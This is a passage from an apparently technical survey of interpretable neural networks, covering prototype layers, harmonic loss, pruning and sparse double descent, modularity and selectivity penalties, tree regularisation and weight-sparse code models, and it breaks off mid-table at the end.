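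Language falls in between. Ok and Lee had Opus design a network for four-option science questions. Opus wrote thousands of short facts, such as that hollow bones make birds light, and stored each one as a row of a sparse table. Over several rounds, the table reached 54.4% accuracy. Networks of similar size trained only on 3,358 example questions reached at most 32.7%, while a language model pretrained on a huge amount of text reached 82.1% after further training on the same questions. In the first version of the table, deleting one fact changed about one answer out of 3,530. This makes the table easy to check and correct, but it covers a much narrower range than the language model.

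Mehta and colleagues saw the same pattern. Opus wrote a network that judges whether a film review is positive, using 1,515 word patterns and a rule for words such as "not", and it did fairly well. Its networks for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing did worse than always giving the most common answer. Some parts of language follow rules that a writer can state, and a network written from those rules can be about as good as the rules are.

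### The average digit as a layer of weights

The 82.0% rule for digits is the simplest kind of prototype network, with the ten average images as its stored examples. It doesn't look like a neural network, but it is one. Write x for the 784 pixel values of an image and m_k for the average image of digit k. The squared distance between them is

$$|x - m_k|^2 = |x|^2 - 2\, m_k \cdot x + |m_k|^2$$

where m_k · x means multiplying matching pixels and adding up the results, and |m_k|² is m_k · m_k. The term |x|² is the same for all ten digits, so it can't affect which one is nearest. Dropping it and dividing the rest by −2 turns the smallest distance into the highest score:

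$$\text{score}_k = m_k \cdot x - \frac{|m_k|^2}{2}$$

A single layer of ten units computes exactly this. The weights into unit k are the pixels of the average image m_k, and the unit's bias is −|m_k|²/2. The network has 7,850 weights, which anyone can read by displaying them as ten pictures.

An example with only two pixels shows how the distances and the scores agree. The new image is (0.8, 0.4).

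| Class | Average image | Squared distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.10 | 0.76 − 0.41 = 0.35 |
| B | (0.3, 0.5) | 0.26 | 0.44 − 0.17 = 0.27 |

Class A is nearer and also has the higher score.

The reverse is more surprising. Take any linear classifier, meaning a network with no hidden layer that gives class k the score w_k · x + b_k and picks the highest. Its weights may look like noise. Adding the same vector v to every w_k adds v · x to every score, so the same class still wins. Now choose v so that, for every class k,

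$$w_k \cdot v = -b_k - \frac{|w_k|^2}{2}$$

For digits, these are ten equations with 784 unknowns. They always have a solution if the weight vectors are independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Call the shifted vectors p_k = w_k + v. Multiplying out |p_k|² and putting in the equation for w_k · v gives

$$p_k \cdot x - \frac{|p_k|^2}{2} = (w_k \cdot x + b_k) + \left(v \cdot x - \frac{|v|^2}{2}\right)$$

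The left side is the score of a nearest-prototype rule with prototypes p_k. The last bracket is the same for every class, so both sides give the same predicted class. Any linear classifier with independent weight vectors is therefore a prototype network.

However, its prototypes need not look like digits, or even like images. For example, suppose there are two pixels, and one class has weights (1, 0) and bias 0 while the other has weights (0, 1) and bias 1. The equations give v = (−0.5, −1.5), so the prototypes are (0.5, −1.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), which can't be images because they include negative brightness values.

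The prototypes aren't unique either. With 784 unknowns and only ten equations, there are infinitely many choices of v, and each gives a different set of ten pictures for the same classifier. Choosing a different v could make the pictures look nicer without changing the classifier's answers, so having prototypes is no evidence that a classifier is readable. Readability depends on whether the prototypes resemble their classes, which ordinary training does nothing to encourage.

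### Harmonic loss

Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, changed the loss so that training does have a reason to make the weights resemble their classes. An ordinary classifier turns its scores into probabilities, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the right class. Harmonic loss is the same except that it calculates the probabilities from distances:

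$$d_k = |x - w_k|, \qquad p_k = \frac{1/d_k^{\,n}}{\sum_j 1/d_j^{\,n}}, \qquad \text{loss} = -\log p_c$$

Here c is the correct class, and n is a fixed number that sets how strongly the nearest class dominates. If the distances to three classes are 1, 2 and 2, the nearest class has a probability of 67% with n = 2 and 89% with n = 4.

With the ordinary loss, the probability of the right class approaches 100% only as the scores grow without limit, so training keeps making the weights larger. With harmonic loss, it reaches 100% when the distance to the right class is zero, so training pulls the weights for each digit towards images of that digit. The weights can't match thousands of different images, so they settle somewhere in the middle.

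Baek and colleagues trained two networks with no hidden layer on MNIST. Test accuracy was 92.49% for the network trained with harmonic loss and 92.50% for the one trained with the ordinary loss. When displayed as pictures, the harmonic weights look like the ten digits, while the ordinary weights don't resemble anything recognizable. Most of the harmonic weights for pixels near the border are almost zero.

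The near tie is expected from the algebra. A rule that picks the nearest w_k is a linear classifier, and almost every linear classifier can be written as such a rule, so both networks could represent practically the same set of functions. Harmonic loss mainly changes the form of the weights. This is a rare case where one can prove why making the weights readable doesn't reduce accuracy.

One advantage that Baek and colleagues claim for the harmonic layer exists only because their ordinary layer has no biases. They show five points in a plane, each its own class, with one in the middle of the other four. The harmonic layer can pick out the middle point and the ordinary layer can't. The algebra also shows that an ordinary layer with biases could compute the same nearest-prototype rule and pick out the middle point too.

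The harmonic weights look like average digits, but they can't be the exact averages, because then the network would be the nearest-average rule, which gets 82.0%. The two differ only in their prototypes, so the extra ten points must come from the differences between the trained weights and the averages. These differences are small enough that the weights still look like digits, but they can change a score substantially because each score adds up hundreds of pixels. If weights run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.05 is hardly visible, but over 100 fully inked pixels it adds up to 5, as much as changing five weights from 0 to 1.

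Looking at the weights for the digit 3 and concluding that the unit stores an average 3 is a good start, but it misses whatever removes more than half of the errors. A network that followed the nearest-average rule would get 1,800 of the 10,000 test images wrong, while the trained network gets 751 wrong. To test a better description, one could ask a person to use it to predict which images the trained network gets right and the nearest-average rule gets wrong.

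Baek and colleagues also tried harmonic loss on five tasks with exact rules, using networks with hidden layers:

- completing a parallelogram on a grid of 25 points
- adding on a clock with 31 hours
- deciding whether two numbers leave the same remainder when divided by 5
- finding parents, grandparents and siblings in a family tree
- combining two ways of reordering four objects

In plots of the vectors learned for each input item, networks trained with harmonic loss produced a nearly perfect grid for the parallelogram task and usually a clean circle for clock addition. In the family-tree task, only a harmonic network recovered the tree. Harmonic networks also needed the same amount of data as ordinary ones or less, and on several tasks they generalised with less delay.

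These pictures show only the input vectors, not the hidden layers that use them. The tasks also have neat geometric solutions, so a loss based on distances suits them well. For text, Baek and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2, an older language model, and got a loss of 3.146 with harmonic loss and 3.159 without it. The harmonic version also used a learning rate ten times as high, which may explain the small gain. Pairs such as "jump" and "jumped" formed more regular patterns in the harmonic version's word vectors, but that doesn't make its hidden layers any easier to read.

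A follow-up, *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* by Miller-Golub, Coil and colleagues (2026), tested other ways to measure distance in larger image and language networks. Distances based on angles gave the best balance of accuracy and energy use on images. However, the study changed only the final layer, not the layers that extract features.

### A readable layer on top of an unreadable one

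A linear classifier on pixels gets about 92.5% of the digits right, while a small trained network gets 96.7%. Pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor measure of how similar two images are. If someone writes the same 6 two pixels further to the left, many pixels change and the image may be closer to a different digit. More accurate prototype networks therefore transform the image before measuring distances.

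Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, built such a network for MNIST. It works as follows:

1. An encoder with four layers of image filters compresses the 784 pixels into 40 numbers.
2. A prototype layer computes the squared distance from these 40 numbers to each of 15 prototypes, which are also lists of 40 numbers.
3. A table of 15 by 10 weights turns the 15 distances into ten scores, one per digit.
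4. A decoder, trained at the same time, turns any list of 40 numbers back into an image, so that people can see what each prototype looks like.

The training loss includes two extra terms to keep the prototypes meaningful. One pulls each prototype towards some training image, and the other pulls each training image towards some prototype. Without the first term, prototypes trained on car pictures stopped looking like real images.

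The network got 99.22% of the test digits right. With an ordinary layer in place of the prototype layer, it got 99.24%, and with the decoder also removed, 99.23%. These differences are one or two images in 10,000. On the car pictures, where the task was to name the viewing angle, the network scored 93.5% with prototypes and 94.2% without, a difference of one image in 154. The prototypes therefore barely reduced accuracy on these tasks.

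The table of weights is easy to read. For the prototype that looks like a 0, the weight for the digit 0 is −25.66, and the other nine lie between about −2 and 6. If an image is far from this prototype, its score for 0 falls sharply. For 14 of the 15 prototypes, the most negative weight belongs to the digit that the prototype resembles. The table also shows the one exception, a prototype that looks like a 2 but counts mainly against 7 and 8.

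Most of the network is still unreadable. Based on the layer sizes Li and colleagues give, the encoder has about 21,700 weights, or 97% of those used to classify an image. The prototypes have 600 and the table has 150. Each prototype is a list of 40 numbers that a person can't interpret until the decoder draws it, and the decoder has about as many weights as the encoder. A person can see that the network placed an image near a certain 6, but can't tell from the weights whether this was because of the loop, the slant or the thickness of the line.

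Nearly all of the accuracy probably comes from the encoder. If it already separates the ten digits cleanly, almost any final layer will classify them well, which would explain why swapping the prototype layer for an ordinary one made no difference. In Ok and Lee's tests on CIFAR-10, the networks that Opus wrote for raw pixels got at most 28%, but a table that it wrote on top of an existing image encoder got 96.1%. Ordinary training on the encoder's output did about as well with only 100 labelled images, so Ok and Lee credit the encoder with the accuracy.

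Rudin is therefore right that prototype networks can match ordinary ones, but this doesn't show that accurate simple models usually exist. It shows that, for images, the final step of an accurate network can be readable. Whether the encoder can be readable too is still open, and none of these experiments was designed to make it readable.

### What trained weights give away

Written networks show which readable solutions exist, but most useful networks are trained. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) measured how much a language model, Astra, can do with both written and trained weights. Their benchmark, WEBench, has 210 tasks on small networks, such as repairing damaged weights, merging two networks into one or finding the largest output a network can produce. Astra could analyse the weights with its own programs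 and run a network at most 50 times, but could not train anything. It passed 1,218 of the 1,461 attempts that counted.

| What determines the right answer | Attempts passed |
|---|---|
| The weights alone | 448 of 448 |
| The weights and a statistical model stated in the task | 256 of 271 |
| How the network behaves on real data that Astra did not receive | 514 of 742 |

In one task where the weights alone were enough, a network of about 20 units contained six hidden counters, and Astra had to say after how many steps each output would repeat. The answer could be more than ten trillion steps, far too many to simulate. Astra read each counter's period from the weights and combined the periods using a classical result about remainders. For example, counters with periods of 7, 11 and 13 are all back at the start after 1,001 steps. Astra got all 20 problems right without running the network.

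Of the 243 failures, 241 involved trained weights, and in 228 the answer also depended on unseen real data. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani say they can't fully separate these two causes, because every task that supplied weights and depended on unseen data used a trained network.

In one typical failure, Astra had to rewrite the last layer of a classifier of 20 pet breeds so that two similar breeds became a single class. It averaged the weights of the two breeds. If a photograph scores 8 for its true breed, 2 for the similar breed and 6 for some other class, the averaged weights give the merged class a score of 5, so the other class wins. Taking the larger of the two weights at each position gives the merged class a score of at least 8, because the inputs to this layer are never negative. That rule passed on eight of ten networks, while Astra's averages passed on none.

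Astra's success on all 448 attempts means that it is very good at tasks in which a calculation on the weights determines the answer, not that trained weights are readable. Someone can also repair or shrink a network without being able to explain how it recognises a dog.

The failures also don't show that the trained weights lacked the necessary information. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani counted a failure only if they had a working solution that followed the rules, and in several groups of tasks a program of 2 to 40 lines was enough. In 15 attempts with unseen photographs, the earlier Astra passed only 1, while a newer version, Astra 6.2, passed 14. The researchers had picked those attempts because the earlier version did badly on them, so some improvement was likely anyway, but an improvement that large was unlikely.

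Trained weights can also reveal facts about the training data. In one task, Astra had to adapt a classifier of 12 pet breeds to photographs with many colour values missing, without seeing any photographs. One layer of the classifier stored how much the output of each of its 96 filters had varied during training. Astra used these 96 numbers to work out how neighbouring colour values are related in typical photographs, then filled in the missing values based on that relationship. It passed 49 of 50 attempts.

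It is much harder to say what a trained network's outputs mean. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 all the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 weights each, as plain text and without any tools. Some of its conclusions were precise. It worked out that one network had stopped training after about three steps. On a CIFAR-10 network, it noticed that four of the ten outputs belonged together, and these were the four vehicle classes.

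Ahmed then renumbered the classes. Opus still found the right group of four, but it named the classes in the usual CIFAR-10 order, so the names were wrong. It also mistook a 99.57% accurate classifier of satellite images for a classifier of animal photographs. Its arithmetic on the weights was sound, but it took the meanings from familiar data sets. These were mostly single runs with one language model, so other models may do better.

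Labelled inputs make a network's weights easier to interpret, but they don't prevent every mistake. Goworek and colleagues trained networks on games of their own, including a version of Whac-A-Mole, and told Astra what kind of object each input stood for. From the weights, Astra correctly inferred that the game had nine holes in three rows of three, and it named the game every time. To catch a mole, the player has to stand on it and choose the action that normally does nothing. Astra inferred instead that stepping on the mole was enough, and that the network avoids the action that normally does nothing.

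## What happens to test accuracy when training favours simple weights

Ordinary training rewards only accurate outputs, so the weights it produces are hard to read. Researchers have tried many ways to make training favour simpler weights besides the description-length penalty and harmonic loss. Some remove weights or whole layers. Others add a penalty to the loss for long connections, for units that respond to the wrong mix of inputs, or for behaviour that a small decision tree can't imitate. Most of these studies measured accuracy carefully, but few checked whether anyone could read the result.

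### Removing the smallest weights

Magnitude pruning rests on the idea that weights close to zero contribute little. The usual version goes as follows:

1. Train the network to the end.
2. Set the smallest 20% of the remaining weights to zero for good.
3. Train the network again to recover the lost accuracy.
4. Go back to step 2 until the network is sparse enough.

Ten rounds leave about 11% of the weights, and 21 rounds leave 0.9%.

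In 2019 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin pruned a trained network, reset the surviving weights to their original random starting values, and trained the sparse network from there. It matched the full network's test accuracy, but did far worse when trained from new random values. They concluded that a large network contains small ones that happen to have good starting values, and called these winning lottery tickets. However, finding a ticket this way requires training the large network first.

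Engineers can often remove 80% to 90% of a network's weights without lowering test accuracy, and sometimes accuracy rises. The traditional explanation is that a smaller network overfits less. Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization* by separating two effects of pruning, extra training and smaller size. One comparison network went through all the extra training but kept every weight. Another had fewer units per layer from the start and trained only once. The table shows test accuracy for VGG-16, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10. For three of the columns, the researchers deliberately mislabelled some of the training images.

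| Method | Correct labels | 15% wrong | 30% wrong | 60% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.4% | 82.5% | 68.5% | 37.3% |
| Pruning | 94.1% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 74.5% |
| Extra training, no weights removed | 94.0% | 84.0% | 71.8% | 40.5% |
| Narrower network | 93.3% | 85.7% | 82.6% | 73.2% |

When the labels are correct, the gain from pruning comes from the extra training, and having fewer weights adds nothing. When many labels are wrong, most of the large gain comes from having fewer weights, and extra training barely helps. Most of the other networks tested gave similar results. One exception was a small network for MNIST, where the lottery-ticket procedure raised accuracy from 97.9% to 98.5%, while extra training alone raised it to only 98.2%.

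The training losses show why fewer weights help when labels are wrong. With 15% wrong labels, the full network's loss on the mislabelled images was 0.06, so it had memorised their labels. The pruned network's loss was 3.28 on those images and 0.31 on the correctly labelled ones. Guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of 2.30, so the pruned network gave the wrong labels less probability than chance, as expected if it had learned what the images show.

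A full network can get the same benefit if a pruned network is first used to find the bad labels. Jin and colleagues trained a full network only on the images whose given labels the pruned network had reproduced. With 60% of the original labels wrong, it reached 82.2% accuracy, well above the pruned network.

It also made surprisingly little difference which weights they removed. Removing them at random, with the same retraining, gave 93.6% accuracy with correct labels and 72.7% with 60% of labels wrong, so the weights left after pruning may not be the essential parts of the computation. Jin and colleagues did not measure readability, but Frankle and Bau found that pruning ResNet-50 left the number of recognisable units about the same.

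### Sparse double descent

The table gives only the best pruned network in each case, so it doesn't show how accuracy changes as pruning continues. In *Sparse Double Descent*, He, Xie and colleagues (2022) measured test accuracy as they progressively pruned networks trained with 20% to 80% of the labels wrong. They used a small network on MNIST, ResNet-18 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes), and ResNet-101 on a reduced version of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. In most cases, accuracy fell, then rose, then fell again.

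| Phase | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Light pruning | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Critical | Still high, about to drop | Falls below the full network's |
| Sweet | Lower | Rises well above it |
| Collapsed | Falls sharply | Falls sharply |

In the critical phase, the network still has enough weights to memorise the wrong labels, but it generalises worse than before. The sweet phase usually begins only after more than 90% of the weights are gone. So when labels are unreliable, someone who prunes a network moderately and stops when accuracy drops will wrongly conclude that sparse networks generalise poorly.

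He and colleagues suggest that the curve depends on how far training moves the weights from their starting values, since networks tend to need to move far to memorise. This distance peaked about where test accuracy was worst on MNIST, but showed no such clear peak on the photographs. They note that distance is an unreliable measure for relu networks, because their weights can be rescaled without changing the function, as with the scrambled XOR network.

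In a more telling experiment, they took networks from the sweet phase, restored the missing weights at zero and continued training with small steps. The networks soon overfitted badly again. Training didn't stay near the good sparse solution once it could use the other weights.

The dip in the critical phase was not visible when all the labels were correct. It also mostly disappeared when He and colleagues looked at each network's best test accuracy during training instead of its final accuracy, so stopping training at the right moment would avoid much of the damage. They also found that sparse networks restarted from new random values sometimes beat lottery tickets with the same connections, which is some evidence against the 2019 account. Like Jin and colleagues, they measured accuracy but not readability.

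### Removing channels and layers during training

Pruning after training wastes work on weights that will disappear. Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito (2026), in *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training*, instead remove the last layers of an image classifier while it is still learning. Their method relies on a ratio that measures how tightly a layer groups images of the same class:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{variance within classes}}{\text{variance between class averages}}$$

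Suppose a layer has one unit, which outputs 1 and 3 for two cats and 7 and 9 for two dogs. The class averages are 2 and 8, the variance within classes is 1 and the variance between the averages is 9, so their ratio is 0.11. If a later layer outputs 1.9 and 2.1 for the cats and 7.9 and 8.1 for the dogs, the ratio drops to about 0.001.

After each pass through the training data, the method computes this ratio for every layer on 5% of the images. If a layer's ratio has risen since the first pass, the method treats the layer as extracting features. If it has fallen, the layer is mostly pulling each class together. Once this division has stayed the same for 15 passes, the method deletes the layers after the split, adds one new output layer and continues training.

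Sciandra and colleagues compared this with early-bird pruning, which developed from the lottery-ticket work. It removes whole channels (the outputs of individual image filters) early in training. The table shows test accuracy for some of their 21 combinations of network and data set. The bird data set has 200 species and only about 6,000 training photographs.

| Network and data | Full network | Early-bird, 30% removed | 50% removed | 70% removed | Last layers removed (share of weights) |
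|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 88.8% | 89.1% | 88.9% | 87.2% | 88.9% (61%) |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 62.5% | 61.1% | 59.3% | 57.3% | 63.7% (35%) |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | 57.3% | 50.3% | 38.2% | 8.0% | 58.2% (77%) |
| ResNet-18, birds | 48.7% | 48.8% | 49.5% | 47.9% | 49.2% (42%) |
| ResNet-10, birds | 36.0% | 35.2% | 36.5% | 36.5% | 25.0% (74%) |

There is clearly no fixed share of weights that one can remove for free. Early-bird pruning could take half of ResNet-18's weights without loss on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100, and it did terribly on VGG-11, where some runs failed altogether. Removing the last layers cost little or nothing in nearly every case, and on CIFAR-100 it slightly improved all six networks they tried. It also reduced the arithmetic needed for training by 8% to 50%. (The large share for VGG-11 is less impressive than it looks, because the connections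 between two of its last layers alone have nearly 17 million weights.)

Sciandra and colleagues suggest that ResNet-10 failed on the birds because the shortened network had too little capacity for such a fine-grained task. But early-bird pruning removed almost as many weights and kept the accuracy, so the number of weights can't be the whole explanation. The network probably needed the depth. Another of their tests, on CIFAR-100, also suggests that the number of weights isn't all that matters. When they cut ResNet-10 at a very early layer and attached a large output layer, it had 6.6 million weights, more than the original, and an accuracy of 24%. With a much smaller output layer that first averaged each channel over the image, it had 82,000 weights and reached 45%.

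Nobody measured readability here either. A network with fewer layers has fewer steps to follow, but the method deletes the last layers, which are the easiest to describe. In fully trained classifiers, they often behave much like a rule that picks the nearest class average. The method keeps the feature extractor, which was also the unreadable part of the prototype networks.

### A penalty on long connections

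Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, went after readability directly. They noticed that brains are modular, with different regions doing different jobs, and guessed that this is partly because long nerve fibres are expensive. An ordinary network has no such cost, since its units have no positions. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, gives every unit a place on a plane and makes long connections costly:

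$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction loss} + \lambda \sum d \times |w|, \qquad d = A \times (\text{sideways distance}) + y$$

Here w is a weight, d is the length of its connection, y is the distance between layers, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Biases have a similar penalty. In some experiments, A was 2 and y was 0.1. A connection straight up to the next layer then has a length of 0.1, and one that also crosses half the width of the layer has a length of 1.1, so the penalty for the same weight is 11 times as large. With A = 0, every connection has the same length and the penalty is ordinary L1.

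Gradient descent alone can leave two units that work together stuck at opposite ends of their layers. The method therefore periodically swaps units within a layer if that shortens the connections. Swapping doesn't change the network's outputs, so it can't reduce accuracy.

Favouring simple weights made test performance slightly worse on some of these tasks. Accuracy stayed at 100% on three simple tasks, including addition on a 59-hour clock, and fell from 98.5% to 98.0% on MNIST, which is a third more errors. On four tasks with numerical answers, the loss rose by factors of 1.3 to 11, but the highest loss was still only 0.0074. In one regression task, the full method had a lower test loss than L1 alone, so making the layout tidier need not worsen test performance beyond the effect of making the weights small.

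Liu and colleagues did read some of the weights, which sets this study apart. In a network trained on a formula containing a square, they found that it computed x² for x between −1 and 1 roughly as

$$x^2 \approx -1.33x + 1.84\,\sigma(1.53x), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

At x = 1 this gives 0.98, which is close. At x = 3, far outside the training range, it gives about 4.4 instead of 9. So a reader can tell from the weights how the network will fail on unfamiliar inputs.

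Even a network with a simple, readable structure can be misinterpreted. The clock network had three visibly separate modules, which were described as cooperating in something like a majority vote. But removing any one module cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. If the modules were voting and each was usually right, losing one shouldn't reduce accuracy that much. The result fits better with the account from Nanda and colleagues, in which the right answer stands out only when several waves are added together.

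Similarly, the network trained to combine reorderings of four objects used exactly nine input features, the number that a standard mathematical description with 3-by-3 tables would need. But Liu and colleagues found that the nine features were not simply a rescaled or mixed version of that description.

They judged readability mostly by looking at diagrams, and they say it is unclear whether the method works on larger problems. Liao, Liu and Tegmark (2023) got a comparable result with a different kind of pressure towards simplicity in *Generating Interpretable Networks Using Hypernetworks*. They trained one network to write weights with short descriptions for another, whose task was to add up the absolute values of 16 numbers. An ordinarily trained network had a lower loss but was much harder to read. One of the simple networks used a trick they hadn't expected, based on the identity |x|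 = 2 × relu(−x) + x.

### Units tied to one class

People who study image classifiers often look for units that respond to a single class, such as a "dog unit", because such units seem easy to understand. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether networks benefit from having them. For each unit, they calculated

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{m - r}{m + r}$$

where m is the unit's average output for its favourite class and r its average output for all the others. A unit that averages 6 for dogs and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. They then subtracted α times the average selectivity from the loss, so a positive α makes units more selective and a negative α makes them less so. Because they changed selectivity during training, and didn't just switch off units afterwards, the results say something about cause and effect.

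ResNet-18 networks trained on the reduced version of ImageNet had a test accuracy of 51.6% when training neither encouraged nor discouraged selectivity. Reducing selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy to 53.6%. At 0.12, accuracy was back to about where it started, and it fell with further reductions. Training that encouraged selectivity reduced accuracy even at the weakest setting tested, and the strongest setting brought it down to about 25%. Each result was an average over 20 networks, so the differences are unlikely to be due to luck.

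In two other networks, trained on CIFAR-10, lowering selectivity did not improve accuracy and reduced it only slightly. ResNet-20 could lose more than half of its selectivity with no drop in accuracy, and losing nearly all of it lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. Raising selectivity reduced accuracy in these networks too.

Selectivity might only have shifted from single units to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations and found that selectivity had fallen there too. They also ruled out the possibility that higher selectivity hurt accuracy by making most units inactive, since most units were still active on at least 80% of the inputs after accuracy had dropped substantially.

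Selectivity for one class is a poor measure of readability, so this result is weaker evidence against readable networks than it looks. A perfect animal detector on CIFAR-10, which outputs 1 for the six animal classes and 0 for the four vehicle classes, would be easy to understand. Yet its selectivity is only 0.29, because it responds to five other animal classes as strongly as to the one it is scored on. The penalty therefore discourages features that several classes could share, which is an example of the critics' worry about forcing networks into a vocabulary that doesn't fit the data. Leavitt and Morcos never asked people to read the units, so their results don't show how much accuracy a network would lose if its units had to be readable but were free to stand for animals, wheels or fur.

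### Networks that a small tree can imitate

In *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2021) wanted networks that a doctor could check by hand. Their penalty is the average number of questions a person would have to answer per patient to follow a decision tree that imitates the network. Like the bit count in the description-length penalty, this number changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't reduce it directly. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second model to estimate the penalty from the weights. This adds computation, because training has to keep building trees and updating the second model.

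They tried the method on speech recognition, treatment data for patients with sepsis or HIV, and standard image sets. They report that networks with a strong tree penalty were more accurate than equally simple ones trained with L1 or L2, at any strength of those penalties. They say the gain in simplicity came "without significant compromises in accuracy". But they accept that on many problems a strong penalty may greatly increase the error because no small tree comes close to a good network. For such cases, they propose a separate tree for each of several regions, such as different categories of intensive-care patients.

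This penalty targets readability more directly than any of the others, since following a small tree is a fair test of whether someone can simulate a model. However, people can follow only the tree, and the weights may be as dense and tangled as before.

Wu and colleagues found that decision trees trained directly on the data were noticeably less accurate than their networks. It is unclear why, if a small tree can imitate the network well. Perhaps the network's outputs are easier to learn from than the original noisy labels, in which case one could keep the tree that imitates the network and discard the network. Or perhaps the network does better specifically on the cases where the two disagree. The tree would then leave out the part that makes the network worth using, and could mislead a doctor who checked a decision against it.

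### Does mild pressure help and strong pressure hurt?

Test accuracy falls when the pressure towards simplicity is strong enough. It collapsed under extreme pruning and when training strongly favoured selective units, and Wu and colleagues expect the same from a strong tree penalty on many problems.

The evidence that mild pressure helps is much weaker. With correct labels, Jin and colleagues got the same gain without removing any weights. With wrong labels, moderate pruning could be worse than none, and the large gains came only at high sparsity. In the selectivity experiments, mild pressure helped one network, but that pressure discouraged the units that people find easy to interpret. Liu and colleagues' penalty did not improve on ordinary training in any task, though accuracy was already perfect in three of the tasks.

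A theorem may help explain this pattern. *Pruning Before Training May Improve Generalization, Provably* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) shows that removing a larger share of the weights before training improves the guarantee on test error, as long as the share stays below a certain threshold. If too large a share is removed, the network can still fit its training data perfectly, but it does so by memorising noise and does no better than guessing on new data. However, the guarantee can improve without accuracy improving, and the theorem doesn't give the threshold for a real network.

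Label quality explains the pruning results better than the strength of the pressure towards simple weights does. A network with fewer weights has less room to memorise wrong labels, which matters when there are many of them. If the labels are right, memorising them does little harm, and removing weights mostly risks losing something useful. This agrees with Semenova and colleagues' argument that noise favours simple models, and with the trade-off that Dziugaite and colleagues describe between overfitting and having too few networks to choose from.

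None of these results shows how much accuracy a network loses when it is made readable. A pruned network can keep its accuracy and still be unreadable, and the accuracy lost by forcing units to be selective may be due to choosing the wrong units. Liu and colleagues come closest to measuring the loss, with half a percentage point on MNIST, but the networks they explained in detail were trained on formulas and other small exact tasks.

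## Language models with most weights set to zero

Gao and colleagues used sparse Python models to measure, more directly than anyone else, how much accuracy a model loses when its weights are made readable. They published their results in November 2025 and presented them at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. Besides measuring accuracy and circuit size, they traced several circuits connection by connection, which the pruning studies never did.

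### Training with a limited number of nonzero weights

The models are close to GPT-2 in design. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called channels, 2,048 of them in most of these experiments. Each layer reads from the channels and adds the result of its calculation back to them. Attention layers move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and layers of ordinary units work on one token at a time. With eight layers of each kind in GPT-2's usual proportions, such a model has about 400 million weights.

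Training differs from the ordinary procedure in one respect:

1. Adjust all the weights by one ordinary training step.
2. In each matrix (table of weights), keep a set number of the largest weights, ignoring their signs, and set the rest to zero.
3. Go back to step 1, lowering the set number little by little.

The number of nonzero weights allowed stops falling halfway through training, or after 80% of it for the largest and sparsest models. Magnitude pruning removes a weight permanently, but here a zero weight can return, because step 1 adjusts the zeros too, and one that grows large enough replaces another weight. In the sparsest models about one weight in 1,000 stays nonzero, which would leave 400,000 out of 400 million. The gradual reduction helped only when Gao and colleagues also raised the learning rate as the number of nonzero weights fell. When they instead penalised the number of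 nonzero weights, the loss was slightly higher at every level of sparsity.

The models also have mild activation sparsity, because at many points only the largest quarter of the values may be nonzero. However, one part of each model is a dense table that gives, for each token, how much more or less likely it makes each possible next token. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has 4.2 million entries, about ten times the 400,000 nonzero weights in the example above. Each entry has an obvious meaning, and because the table stores common token pairs, the sparse weights don't have to.

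The training text was also easier than ordinary code. OpenAI's GPT-4 models wrote all of its about 35 billion tokens, 10 billion of which were deliberately simple and repetitive. Gao and colleagues hoped this would let interesting circuits appear in small models, but they didn't test how much difference it made.

### Finding the smallest circuit for a task

In each of the 20 tasks, the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. The tasks include closing strings and lists correctly, telling whether a variable holds a set or a string, using a file's name to decide whether to open it for reading or writing, and deciding whether a line that starts a loop needs "in" or a colon next.

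To find the part of a model that does a task, Gao and colleagues gave every node a switch. A node here is much smaller than a layer: it is a single unit, a single channel as one layer reads or writes it, or a single number inside an attention layer. A typical model has more than 100,000 of them. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value over the training text. The search then works as follows:

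1. Give each node i a number mᵢ between −1 and 1. The node is on if mᵢ is positive and off otherwise.
2. Adjust these numbers, but none of the model's weights, to reduce the task loss plus a small charge for each node that is on.
3. Look for the exact number of nodes at which the task loss reaches 0.15.

A loss of 0.15 means the model gives the right token a probability of about 86%, since e^(−0.15) is about 0.86. Guessing evenly between two tokens would give a loss of 0.69. A switch changes in jumps, as the description-length penalty does, so in step 2 Gao and colleagues used the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead.

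To tune the settings of their search procedure, the researchers ran it 256 times for each combination of model and task. The first attempts were generally poor. The circuits found after tuning were far smaller than those the researchers got by ranking nodes by estimated importance and keeping the top ones.

Freezing nodes at their averages is a stricter test than a common alternative, replacing a node's value with its value on a paired prompt. In the set-or-string task, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping values between them would leave the name in place, and the search would miss the part of the circuit that copies it. In early experiments, swapping made good scores much easier to get, but the circuits were unsatisfying to read.

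### The trade-off that the experiments measured

The 16-fold difference in circuit size between sparse and dense models of equal loss is a count of edges, the nonzero weights that connect the surviving nodes. Changing one thing at a time had these effects:

| Change | Loss on code | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total number of weights | Worse | Smaller |
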